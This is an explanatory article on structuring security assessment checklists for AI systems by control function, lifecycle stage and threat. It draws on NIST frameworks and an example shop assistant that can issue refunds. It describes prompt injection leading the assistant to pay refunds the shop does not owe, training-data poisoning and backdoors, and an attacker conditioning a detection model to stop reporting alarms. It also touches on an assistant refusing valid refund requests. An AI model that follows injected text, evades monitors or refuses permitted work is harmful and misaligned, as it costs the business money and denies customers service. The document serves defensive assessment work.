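# Organising security assessment checklists for AI systems by lifecycle stage and control function

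## What an AI security assessment checks and how its questions can be grouped

An AI security assessment systematically checks whether the measures that protect an AI system exist and work. Organisations run these assessments on systems they build or buy, and their customers, auditors and regulators may ask to see the results. The assessor usually works from a checklist of statements about the system and compares each one with evidence. Much of the work resembles assessing other software, since an AI system also runs on servers, has user accounts and depends on a network. But it contains a model whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules, and an attacker can sometimes change or exploit that behaviour without breaking into anything.

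A full checklist can run to hundreds of questions, and their arrangement affects what people notice. If they are grouped by control function, such as protecting or detecting, it is easy to spot a function with no questions. Grouping them by lifecycle stage helps a project manager see what has to be ready before launch, but duties that don't belong to a particular stage may be left out.

### Controls, check items, evidence and findings

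A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a security risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control* in its glossary as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means that people can get it when they need it. NIST's entry for *security control and privacy control* includes a wider definition from the professional association ISACA, which counts policies, procedures and organisational structures as means of managing risk. Controls therefore include both encryption and a rule that two people must approve any change to a model.

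A check item is one line of a checklist that expresses a control as a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. Evidence is anything the assessor reads, hears or observes that bears on the statement, such as a configuration file, an interview with an engineer or a test result. A finding is the assessor's conclusion about a check item, together with the evidence for it.

People can fill in a checklist without looking at the system. NIST (2022) warns in the executive summary of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* (SP 800-53A) that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork for auditors. Their purpose, according to the passage reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, is to verify that controls are in place and meet their goals. The guide therefore breaks each control into "determination statements", which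 are narrow claims that follow the control's wording, and pairs them with things to assess and methods for assessing them. A good checklist item works like one of these statements.

### An example system and one item rewritten

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support assistant. The shop uses a supplier's language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The shop has also fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on past support tickets. When a customer writes in, the software around the model fetches relevant help pages and passes them to the model with the customer's message and the shop's standing instructions. The model writes a reply. It can also call a refund service to issue refunds of up to $100.

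A first draft of the checklist might contain this line:

> The refund function is adequately protected against misuse.

Two careful assessors could disagree about it for ever, because neither "adequately" nor "misuse" has a fixed meaning. One of them might accept it on the ground that the standing instructions forbid refunds above $100. That is weak protection. The instructions are text that the model usually follows, and other text can sometimes override them. A better line would be:

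> The refund service rejects every request from the assistant that would bring the total refunded on one order above $100.

The new version places the limit in the refund service, which is ordinary software and applies the rule regardless of what the model writes. It also clarifies whether the limit applies to each request separately, which the phrase "up to $100" left unclear. With a separate limit for each request, a customer could talk the assistant into ten refunds of $60 on the same order.

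The assessor can now check the claim by looking for the rule in the service's code, which should contain it. In a test copy of the system, the assessor can use the assistant's own credentials to request $100 for an order, then $1 more, and see whether the second request fails. Payment records from live use may also show an order that exceeded the limit. The assessor might then record the claim as false because the service checks each request separately and paid $60 twice on the same test order.

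The checklist needs a separate item for whether the service also records each rejection, because an item that combines two claims can be half true. The rewritten item also does not cover a fraudster who opens fifty orders and collects an $80 refund on each. A limit on total refunds per day would address that, but it is a separate control and needs its own item.

### What needs protection, and from what

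NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its examples of components to cover are training and test data, configuration settings and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. One planned use case is an assistant built on a language model, which is close to the shop's system.

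The phrase "Super Intelligence" in that title comes from a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI). The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that SI takes over the existing legal definition of AI, so the term covers an ordinary chatbot and does not imply a machine that surpasses people. Earlier documents keep their wording. As a result, NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). Its Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, is now the *Cyber SI Profile*, although the draft text still has "Artificial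 Intelligence" in the title. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that agencies' websites were still mixing the two terms in early December.

A working assistant has more parts than data, weights and settings. For the shop, an assessor would want to cover at least these:

| Part | In the support assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
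| Training data | The past tickets, and the supplier's own training data | Somebody plants false examples, or customers' details leak |
| Weights | The supplier's original model and the shop's fine-tuned version | A thief copies them, or an insider swaps in an altered version |
| Prompts | The standing instructions, the customer's message and the help pages, all of which reach the model as text | Hostile text takes over from the instructions |
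| Pipelines | The scripts and services that collect tickets, fine-tune the model, test it and release it | A compromised script changes the model before release |
| Interfaces | The chat window, and the connection between the shop's software and the model | Unlimited queries let an attacker probe the model or run up costs |
| Connected tools | The refund service and the search over help pages | The assistant pays refunds that the shop does not owe |

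The same part can need more than one kind of protection. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, considers confidentiality, integrity and availability at each step of building and running a model. It lists only integrity challenges for data collection and curation, but all three kinds for training. The shop's tickets also need confidentiality from the day the shop collects them, because they contain names, addresses and complaints.

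Six attacks come up throughout the literature on AI security:

- Poisoning: an attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants.
- Evasion: an attacker changes an input, often slightly, so that the model misjudges it.
- Prompt injection: an attacker writes text that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction.
- Model extraction: an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model.
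- Inversion: an attacker works backwards from a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Documents differ in how they name and divide types of attack. ETSI uses four headings: poisoning, input attack and evasion, backdoor attacks, and reverse engineering. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger in the input, and poisoning is one way to install it.

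Several of these attacks require no break-in. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) contrast them with espionage against a computer network, where intruders gain entry and establish a presence before they act. An attacker can carry out prompt injection through the same public interface that customers use. Evasion can also be hard to notice. In one well-known case, noise too faint for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ee and colleagues also cite research from 2023 in which attack texts, generated automatically on openly available models, worked on closed commercial ones. The shop therefore cannot rely on the secrecy of its supplier's model to prevent such attacks.

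Poisoning is a risk even for a company that did not train its own model from scratch. Anybody who can open a ticket with the shop can contribute to the next round of fine-tuning. Ee and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users induced to produce highly offensive content within 24 hours of its launch in 2016, as a case of malicious input to a system that learns while in use. The shop's assistant learns only when the shop fine-tunes it again, which leaves time to inspect the tickets first, provided that somebody has made this inspection a control.

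### Three ways to group the work

Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote a paper in October 2023, posted in 2024, that compares grouping security work by function, by lifecycle and by threat. The following sections use that comparison. The paper is about defence in depth, the principle that protection should not depend on any single layer. It opens with the bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, and the last one held. Ee and colleagues argue that people need a view of the whole field before they can decide where several layers are necessary, and that cybersecurity offers more than one way to get it.

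A functional grouping lists the essential kinds of activity an organisation must perform and ties each to outcomes. Both NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) take this form. It is meant to support high-level decisions about risk and resources. Ee and colleagues think it is strongest on organisation-wide work, such as governance, staff training and protection against insiders, because such work helps even against attacks that nobody has yet seen. They also expect its focus on outcomes to keep people who apply it well out of "the trap of 'checklist compliance'". However, the approach is general, and a long list of good activities gives little help in deciding which matter most or whether together they would stop a particular attack.

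Grouping by lifecycle assigns security activities to each phase of a system's life, from planning through training and release to daily operation. It is meant to give a view of the whole process, and Ee and colleagues value it especially because it encourages "shifting left", which means dealing with problems early, when fewer other components depend on the faulty one. They compare finding problems late to discovering defective steel rods in the concrete of a finished skyscraper. If developers think about logging only at the end, they may already have written code whose security events are hard to record or interpret. A lifecycle view also draws attention to decisions such as whether to release a model at all, and to the monitoring that must follow release.

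Grouping by lifecycle stage can miss activities that span every phase, which the functional grouping is good at catching. The lifecycle view also centres on the organisation's own work. Ee and colleagues note that outside developers quickly began to build autonomous agents on GPT-4 after its release, and a plan that follows only the developer's own phases can miss such uses.

The threat-based grouping collects the tactics, techniques and procedures that attackers use, so that defenders can prepare for them. The main model is ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attacks on computer systems from the US non-profit MITRE, which also maintains ATLAS, a counterpart for machine learning. This grouping makes an assessment more realistic, because a defence that looks sensible to its builders may fail against someone who searches for its gaps. But it covers only adversaries, so it would miss a case where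 the shop's assistant misreads an honest complaint and refunds the wrong order.

Defenders also need more than a catalogue of attacks to know what to do about them. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 large and medium-sized enterprises in which 81% used ATT&CK, but only 57% of respondents called it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. They count the other 43% as not finding it useful for this, but some of those may have come from the 19% that did not use it, so the figure is weak evidence against the approach. The survey also found that 43% of organisations had trouble matching the events they recorded to the attacks in the catalogue, which is more telling.

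Four check items for the shop show how the groupings differ in practice:

| Check item | By function | By lifecycle stage | By threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund service rejects requests that would take an order's refunds above $100 | Protecting | Design, with a test before deployment | Prompt injection |
| Every ticket in the fine-tuning data has passed a documented review | Protecting | Development | Poisoning |
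| A named manager answers for the assistant's security | Governing | No single stage | No single attack |
| Staff can switch off refunds within ten minutes | Responding | Design, then use after deployment | Prompt injection, with no place for ordinary faults |

Only the functional grouping has an obvious place for the manager's responsibility. The ticket review benefits most from being assigned a lifecycle stage, because it is of little use after fine-tuning. The threat column shows why an instruction in the prompt would not have been enough to enforce the refund limit.

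Ee and colleagues regard the three approaches as complementary and recommend starting with functions, mainly because NIST had already published a detailed framework of that kind for AI, while descriptions of the AI lifecycle still lacked an agreed form. They rely on reasoning and experience from cybersecurity, apart from a trial of two of the groupings on AI companies' voluntary pledges, and they do not compare assessors who worked with different lists. They also write for developers of the most advanced models, who control far more of the lifecycle than an organisation that adapts a supplier's product. Part of their advice depended on what existed in 2023, when NIST's SP 800-53 listed over 1,000 controls for conventional systems and they could find no comparable catalogue for advanced AI. The overlay project has since begun to supply AI-specific guidance on those controls.

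## Grouping controls by function

Ee and colleagues advise starting with functions, which leaves a choice between two sets published by NIST. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF 2.0) has six functions for managing cybersecurity in any kind of organisation: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI RMF has four functions for managing all AI risks, including security: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

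### The structure of CSF 2.0

*The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024) sets out the results, called outcomes, that an organisation should aim for. The six functions contain 22 categories, and the categories contain 106 subcategories, the smallest unit. Each subcategory has a code. In PR.AA-05, for example, PR stands for Protect and AA for the category on identity and access. This subcategory covers access permissions, which should follow the principle of least privilege, meaning that a person or program gets only the access it needs. The numbering has gaps where NIST moved subcategories from the previous version, so a list that jumps from ID.AM-05 to ID.AM-07 is not missing an entry.

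Govern has 31 subcategories, Protect 22, Identify 21, Respond 13, Detect 11 and Recover 8. According to NIST, neither the size nor the order of the functions reflects their importance, so a checklist need not copy these proportions.

An assessor has to rewrite each of the 106 subcategories for the system at hand before using it as a question. NIST describes them as "not a checklist of actions to perform" and leaves each organisation to decide how to achieve them. Many also combine several claims. GV.RR-02, for example, covers security roles that are "established, communicated, understood, and enforced", and each of those four claims needs its own evidence. For the shop's support assistant, PR.AA-05 might become "The assistant's account can call only the help-page search and the refund service", which the assessor can check with a few test calls to other services. NIST's online supplements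 give example steps for each outcome and point to more detailed standards, including the SP 800-53 catalogue, which can help with the rewriting.

### Why five functions became six

The functions date from 2013, when President Obama ordered a voluntary framework to protect critical infrastructure. NIST first proposed Know, Prevent, Detect, Respond and Recover. After a workshop in San Diego that July, it changed the first two to Identify and Protect, according to its *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2013). Many participants had also observed that the sequence made the functions look like steps. The first full version, *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014), states that the functions do not form a sequence and that organisations can perform them continuously and at the same time.

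NIST explains only briefly why there are five functions. Its training page *The CSF 1.1 Five Functions* describes them as the "five primary pillars" of a successful cybersecurity programme. The 2014 framework gives a more practical reason, that the functions fit existing methods for managing incidents. People need to know what they have and protect it before an attack, notice the attack, and then contain it and restore what it damaged. Neither document reports a comparison with a different set, so the five are best treated as a convention that many organisations share.

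Version 1.1 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), from 2018, still placed governance inside the Identify function. In its *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Concept Paper*, NIST (2023) said this had created overlap between governing risk and managing it. A separate function would show that governance decisions set priorities for all the other work. It would also match the AI RMF, which already had a Govern function in draft. According to Federal News Network, Cherilyn Pascoe, who led the CSF programme, told a webinar, "This is not a decision that we're making lightly", because policies and standards around the world had adopted the five existing functions.

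The concept paper also raised the possibility of a separate function for supply-chain risk. NIST instead made it a category of Govern, with ten subcategories, almost a third of that function's total. This category is one of the most relevant parts of the framework for an organisation that depends on another company's model.

CSF 2.0 calls for organisations to address all six functions at the same time. Work on Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect should happen continuously, while Respond and Recover should always be ready for use. An assessor therefore cannot mark Respond as "not applicable" because an organisation has never had an incident, and has to look at its incident response exercises instead. Likewise, a project manager shouldn't schedule Identify for January and Protect for February. If an organisation gives its AI assistant a new tool, it has to update the inventory, permissions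 and alerts together.

### The six functions applied to the support assistant

The Govern function covers the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk. The assessor asks who decides how much risk to accept and who is accountable for the result.

- *The shop's directors have approved a maximum monthly loss from wrongful refunds.* A signed decision that gives the amount would settle this, but a finance manager's recollection would not.
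- *The model supplier's contract requires it to report any breach of the shop's data within 48 hours.* The assessor reads the signed contract and any standard terms that it incorporates.

Under Identify, the organisation works out what assets it has and what could go wrong with them. Assets include hardware, software, data, services and people.

- *The inventory lists every stored version of the fine-tuned model.* The assessor compares the inventory with the files in storage, and a single unlisted file makes the statement false.
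- *The risk register has an entry for hostile instructions hidden in a help page.* The entry itself is sufficient evidence, since the register is simply the shop's list of known risks.

The second item shows only that the shop knows about the problem, so it can be true even if the assistant has no protection against the attack.

The Protect function covers safeguards that make an attack less likely or less damaging, including staff training and backups.

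- *The release script rejects any model file that differs from the approved one.* In a test copy of the system, the assessor changes one number in the approved file and tries to release it. The script can catch the change by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short values calculated from a file's contents.
- *The fine-tuning data contains no payment card numbers.* The assessor runs an automated search over the whole dataset. Reading a sample of tickets could prove the statement false but could not prove it true.

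Detect is about finding and analysing possible attacks, or how the shop would notice that something was wrong.

- *The engineer on duty receives an alert when the assistant issues more than 30 refunds in an hour.* The assessor makes 31 small refunds in the test copy and checks whether the alert arrives.
- *Staff open every alert within one working day.* The alert system's timestamps for the past three months would settle this.

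The first alert would catch a fraudster who collects refunds on fifty orders within an hour, but not one who spreads them over a week.

Respond covers what people do once they have found an incident. They need to contain it, work out what happened and tell those affected.

- *Staff can remove a hostile help page from the assistant's search within 30 minutes.* A timed exercise with a harmless test page provides the evidence.
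- *Staff can list every customer who received a reply from a given version of the model.* The assessor picks a version, asks for the list and checks it against several conversations from that period.

The Recover function covers restoring systems and services after an incident. The assessor asks how the organisation returns to normal operation and how it knows that the restored system is safe to use.

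- *Staff can restore the previous approved model within four hours.* The assessor times a restoration in the test copy.
- *The release script blocks a restored model that has not passed the release tests.* The assessor tries to release one without a test result.

The time limits and thresholds in these items are examples. The shop has to choose its own and should base them on the losses its directors have agreed to accept.

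### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides its functions into categories and subcategories. Govern applies throughout an organisation's work on AI risk, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a particular system at particular stages of its lifecycle.

| Function | Purpose | Question | Check item for the assistant | Evidence |
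|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Establish accountability, culture and processes for AI risk | Who is responsible for the organisation's AI, and under what rules? | A written policy lists the requests that the assistant must pass to a person | The approved policy |
| Map | Identify risks in their context | What is the system for, and whom could it harm? | The assistant's documentation lists the uses that the shop has ruled out | The documentation |
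| Measure | Analyse and assess the risks | How serious are they, and how does the organisation know? | The shop has measured how often the assistant refuses valid refund requests in each language it supports | Test results for each language |
| Manage | Prioritise the risks and act on them | Which risks need action, and what kind? | Every risk rated high has a recorded decision to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it | The risk register, line by line |

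Both frameworks have a Govern function, but its scope differs. In CSF 2.0 it covers cybersecurity risk, including risk from suppliers, while in the AI RMF it extends to harm that involves no attacker, such as an assistant that treats speakers of one language worse than others. Some tasks also fall under different functions. The AI RMF puts an inventory of AI systems under Govern, as item Govern 1.6, but CSF 2.0 puts inventories under Identify. When NIST described the new CSF function as consistent with the AI RMF, it was referring to Govern's shared role across the other functions.

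Measure and Manage don't match single CSF functions either. Testing the shop's assistant with hostile messages before launch is part of Measure, and in CSF 2.0 it falls under Identify, which covers finding vulnerabilities and learning from security tests. Monitoring for hostile messages after launch is also part of Measure, but the closest CSF function is Detect. The comparison of refusal rates between languages has no clear place in CSF 2.0, because unequal treatment is not in itself a security failure.

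Manage activities are split across even more CSF 2.0 functions. Deciding how to treat a risk falls under Identify (ID.RA-06), adding the refund limit under Protect, switching off refunds during an attack under Respond, and restoring the service under Recover. An organisation that converts one checklist into the other by renaming the headings will therefore misplace many items.

The AI RMF is also under revision, as the White House's AI Action Plan directed in July 2025. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an unofficial article for risk managers, reported in March 2026 that the revision removes some language but keeps the four functions, and that NIST had not yet published version 1.1. Another unofficial page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), reported that no draft had appeared by April. Both accounts are months old as of December 2026, so an assessor should check NIST's website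 before citing version 1.0 as current.

### Choosing between the two sets

For a security assessment, CSF 2.0 provides better main headings than the AI RMF. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) explain in NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that the AI RMF covers the responsible use of AI broadly and points to the CSF as one of the tools for managing cybersecurity risk. The CSF's functions also separate preventing an attack from detecting it and recovering from it, which are different jobs and often done by different people. The AI RMF combines much of that work under Manage.

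The AI RMF suits an assessment that also covers unfairness, unreliability or other harms that can occur without a security failure. It may also be more practical for an organisation that already reports on its AI systems under the framework's four functions.

Where both kinds of question are in scope, the assessor can decide item by item. If a failure would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its information, the item goes in the security checklist under a CSF function. Otherwise it goes in a separate list under an AI RMF function. A single list with all ten functions as headings would be confusing because it would have two groups called Govern and several possible places for the same test. A column for the corresponding AI RMF function avoids this.

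### A published checklist arranged by function

MTSI's *Adaptive AI Risk & Assurance Framework Assessment Checklist* (AAIRAF), from October 2025, is a full-length example of a checklist organised by function. MTSI, a US company, wrote it to accompany its own framework, and its intended uses include weapon systems and healthcare devices. The checklist illustrates this structure but does not show that assessments based on it find more problems.

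The checklist has 102 questions in eight groups. The assessor rates each question yes, no, partial or not applicable and records notes on the evidence.

| Group | Questions | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Programme management | 16 | Leadership and budget for AI security |
| Identify | 16 | Inventory of models and datasets |
| Protect | 17 | Access to training data |
| Detect | 10 | Monitoring for unusual inputs |
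| Respond | 12 | Isolating a compromised model |
| Recover | 8 | Testing a restored model |
| Cloud | 8 | Rotation of access keys |
| Embedded | 15 | Protection of a device against tampering |

Embedded systems are computers built into other equipment, such as medical devices. A questionnaire about the model's supplier, data and software dependencies follows the main checklist.

Three of the eight groups are not functions, and they seem to exist for two different reasons. Programme management is a separate group because the checklist uses the five older functions, which have no separate place for leadership, budgets or policy. CSF 2.0 had added a Govern function 20 months earlier. Under that version, the questions on leadership, resources, policies, supplier contracts and reporting would all go under Govern, and those on staff training under Protect. The question about an AI ethics committee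 would fit the AI RMF better. Most of this group therefore reflects the choice of an older set of functions and is weak evidence that functions in general leave governance out.

The arrangement has also led to repetition. The group called "Identify" in the checklist's overview is headed "Identify & Govern AI Risk" inside, and it includes questions on policies, responsibilities and human oversight, which programme management also covers. An assessor would have to collect much of the same evidence twice. This overlap is very close to the one that led NIST to separate Govern from Identify.

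The cloud and embedded groups instead sort questions by where the system runs, so an assessor can skip all 15 embedded questions for a system like the shop's assistant. But every question in these groups also has a function. Rotating access keys is protection, for example, and looking for unusual sensor data is detection. Because these questions are at the end of the list, somebody who reads only the Protect group will miss some protective controls. It would be better to put every question under its function and add a column showing whether it applies to all systems, cloud systems or embedded ones.

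Anyone who borrows from the checklist should also edit its questions. One combines six claims by asking whether backup and recovery strategies are "defined and tested" for models, training data and infrastructure. All eight cloud questions are numbered 5.1, so the number alone does not show which question a finding refers to. The text also contains the phrase "incident Rating plans", apparently because someone replaced "response" with "Rating" throughout the document.

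### Items that serve two functions

Logging appears in four groups of the MTSI checklist. Programme management has a question about recording the system's decisions, and Protect has one about audit trails of its inputs, outputs and internal decisions. Detect covers analysing logs for suspicious activity, and the cloud group covers the cloud provider's logging services. The first two are hard to tell apart, but Detect is separate because it covers analysing logs rather than creating them.

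CSF 2.0 handles this by dividing the work. Generating log records belongs to Protect (PR.PS-04), and monitoring systems for signs of trouble belongs to Detect (DE.CM). Preserving data about an incident belongs to Respond (RS.AN-07). A checklist can follow the same approach:

1. Split the item if it contains more than one claim.
2. Place each claim under the function where CSF 2.0 has a matching subcategory.
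3. If there is no match, choose the function that describes the control's immediate effect.
4. Name any other functions it supports in a second column, but count the item only once.

In the shop's checklist, "The refund service records every rejected request" therefore goes under Protect, with Detect and Respond in the second column. Some people would expect it under Detect, since a record does not stop anything by itself, so assessors can use the CSF code as a neutral way to settle the disagreement. They can compare results only if they all put the item in the same place.

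Other controls are also easy to misplace. Making and testing backups belongs under Protect (PR.DS-11), while restoring from them belongs under Recover. An incident response plan belongs under Identify (ID.IM-04), but carrying it out belongs under Respond. The second column lets someone preparing for an incident find the plan and the backups along with the Respond and Recover items.

Counting each item once matters when the shop adds up its results. If the record of rejected refunds counted under Protect, Detect and Respond, one missing log would look like three failures. Detect could also look covered because the log was working, even if nobody was reading it.

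## How well NIST's functions fit AI systems

None of the 106 subcategories in CSF 2.0 mentions models, training data or prompts. An assessor who uses them for an AI system needs to know which work unchanged, which need extra check items, and whether the subcategories omit anything important. NIST has so far addressed these questions in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, in which Megas and colleagues go through every subcategory and note what AI changes.

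### The draft Cyber AI Profile

A community profile applies the CSF to the concerns that a group of organisations share. NIST has made others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The AI profile assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and needs to extend it. It has three focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting AI systems, including their data, their suppliers and the infrastructure that trains and runs them.
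- Defend is about using AI to improve an organisation's own defences, for example to sort security alerts, and about the risks of doing so.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

Secure is the main focus area for the online shop's support assistant. Defend would matter if the shop also used AI to look for suspicious logins. Thwart applies even to a company that has no AI of its own.

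The draft has one table for each CSF function and one row for each subcategory. Each row contains general considerations that apply to more than one focus area, then a separate entry for each area with a proposed priority from 1 to 3. Priority 1 is high, and organisations should usually deal with those subcategories first. Priority 2 is moderate, and priority 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say means less urgent, not low. The priorities don't measure how hard an outcome is to achieve.

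Many entries consist of the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which means the team found nothing specific to AI in that subcategory and considers the organisation's existing security work sufficient.

### Two rows compared

ID.AM-01 and ID.AM-07 both concern inventories, but AI affects them very differently.

ID.AM-01 covers the hardware inventory. Its Secure entry has priority 3 and uses the standard phrase. The servers that run the shop's assistant go on the same list as the shop's other servers, and the assessor checks that list in the usual way. The only AI-specific advice in the row is under Defend, which advises organisations to list the specialised processors that run their defensive AI so that they know they have enough computing power during an attack.

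ID.AM-07 is the inventory of data, and its Secure entry has priority 1. Megas and colleagues want organisations to track provenance, meaning where the data came from and what has happened to it since, because an unexplained change could be a sign of poisoning. The inventory should also cover conditions that travel with the data, such as customers' consent. Some of the necessary information is new, because a training script may alter data in memory without saving the result, so the stored files are not exactly what the model learned from.

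The shop's script might, for instance, remove names from tickets just before fine-tuning. Two check items would cover this:

- *The data inventory identifies the exact set of tickets used for each version of the fine-tuned model.*
- *The data inventory identifies the version of the script that prepared those tickets.*

An ordinary list of the shop's databases might satisfy ID.AM-07 as NIST worded it, but it would fail both of these items.

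### Counting the Secure entries

Counting the Secure entries in all six tables gives a rough measure of how much AI changes each function. In the table below, "phrase only" entries contain just the standard phrase. "Phrase and reason" entries keep the same methods but explain why the subcategory matters for AI. One of these ten entries, for DE.CM-06, uses different wording in place of the standard phrase. The last column counts entries with AI-specific advice.

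| Function | Subcategories | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | Phrase only | Phrase and reason | AI-specific advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
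| Total | 106 | 23 | 33 | 50 | 48 | 10 | 48 |

For 58 of the 106 subcategories, the draft has no new method for securing AI. This suggests that much of an existing security assessment can be reused if it covered the AI system. For example, if the shop has recently checked its rules for locking server rooms, it can reuse that check once it knows that the assistant's servers are in one of those rooms.

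The AI-specific advice appears in 24 of the 43 subcategories (56%) under Identify and Protect, but in only 11 of the 32 (34%) under Detect, Respond and Recover. This may be because AI makes less difference once an attack has begun, or because the team had less to say about incidents involving AI. Some of the cases below suggest the second explanation.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the totals. Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities and considerations "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both, and they expect organisations to adjust the priorities. The priority and advice columns also mostly record the same judgement, since 47 of the 50 subcategories with priority 3 have only the standard phrase as advice.

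A reader who stops at the standard phrase can also miss advice elsewhere in the row. Of the 48 phrase-only subcategories, 13 have advice under general considerations. For example, the Secure entry for GV.SC-02, which covers suppliers' responsibilities, is the standard phrase, but the general column recommends a "bill of materials" that lists an AI system's components. The other 35 have no advice in either column, and they include all 19 phrase-only subcategories under Detect, Respond and Recover.

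The biggest limitation is that the table has rows only for existing subcategories, so it can show that an outcome needs extra work for AI but not that NIST left an outcome out. The count therefore measures only how far AI changes the CSF's existing outcomes. Difficult cases are a better test of whether those outcomes are complete.

### Govern: responsibility for an autonomous action

Suppose a customer tricks the assistant into refunding an order that was never returned. The support manager runs the service, an engineer connected the assistant to the refund system, and a supplier provided the model. Each could plausibly blame another.

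This problem fits under GV.RR-02 in CSF 2.0, which covers security roles and responsibilities. The draft's general advice there is to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions. The Secure entry leaves organisations to decide who is accountable when a system acts autonomously, and gives the subcategory priority 3, which seems low for an assistant that can pay out money. At a workshop on the draft in January 2026, participants described new governance committees and posts such as chief AI officer, but NIST reported that they still had questions about accountability for AI security.

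Naming someone is also not enough if that person cannot act. The shop could add this item:

- *The manager responsible for the assistant can order refunds to be switched off without anyone else's approval.*

The assessor would look for this authority in the written policy and ask the engineers on duty whose order they would follow.

### Identify: an inventory of prompts and weights

ID.AM-02 covers inventories of software, services and systems, while ID.AM-07 covers inventories of data. Model weights resemble both, since the shop installs them as a file, like software, but they result from training on customers' tickets. Megas and colleagues point out that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach in use.

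Prompts are even easier to overlook. A support manager may edit the assistant's standing instructions in a web form without thinking of it as a software change, even though one new sentence can alter how the assistant handles every refund.

The Secure entry for ID.AM-02 contains the standard phrase and a warning that AI inside purchased products can be hard to spot. The Defend entry is more useful because it lists models, connections between programs, access keys, agents and data as things to include, together with their permissions. Prompts appear under a different function, in the Defend entry for PR.PS-01 on configuration management, so someone who read only the Secure entries under Identify would miss them.

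Identify still works as a heading, but the checklist should name these assets:

- *The inventory lists every version of the standing instructions used in the past year.*
- *The inventory gives the version of the supplier's model that the assistant uses.*

If the shop never holds a copy of the supplier's weights, the supplier's model belongs in the inventory of supplier services (ID.AM-04), and the shop should ask the supplier for evidence of how it protects the weights.

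### Protect: a weakness that no patch removes

Suppliers can usually patch an ordinary software bug, and PR.PS-02 covers installing the patch. Prompt injection is harder to fix because there is no single faulty line of code to replace. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data. Under PR.IR-03, they add that reverting to an earlier version may not help, because it may have the same weakness, and that building a resistant model may be difficult.

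Protect can accommodate this because it covers all kinds of safeguards. PR.AA-05 limits the assistant's permissions. PR.PS-05 deals with agents that can run their own code, an ability the draft recommends restricting, isolating, monitoring or removing in most applications. The shop's refund limit is another such safeguard.

The assessor should therefore not accept a record of installed patches as proof that all known weaknesses are under control. A better item would be:

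- *For every known weakness in the model that has no fix, the risk register names a control outside the model that limits the damage.*

This record belongs under Identify, while the controls it lists belong under Protect and need their own checklist items. An entry containing only "the standing instructions forbid this" would fail because it lists no control outside the model.

### Detect: no stable picture of normal behaviour

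Security monitoring often compares activity with what is normal. This is difficult for an AI system that can answer the same question in different words and may behave differently after each update. Customer behaviour also changes, and a burst of refund requests could mean fraud or a faulty product.

DE.CM-09, on monitoring computers, software and data, has priority 1 under Secure. The draft suggests monitoring the system's inputs and outputs for hostile messages and anomalous behaviour, but does not explain how to decide what is anomalous. The Secure entry for DE.AE-08, on the criteria for declaring an incident, contains only the standard phrase.

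An attacker can also change what a monitoring system treats as normal. Megas and colleagues describe a detection model that keeps learning from a network's daily activity. The attacker repeatedly sets off an alarm while leaving the network unharmed, until the model learns to treat the pattern as a false alarm and stops reporting it. Megas and colleagues propose either stopping the model from learning while in use or checking the data it learns from.

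Simple statistics have the same weakness. Suppose the shop gets an alert only when weekly refunds rise more than 20% above the previous week's total. A fraudster who raises the total by 15% every week would double it in five weeks without triggering an alert.

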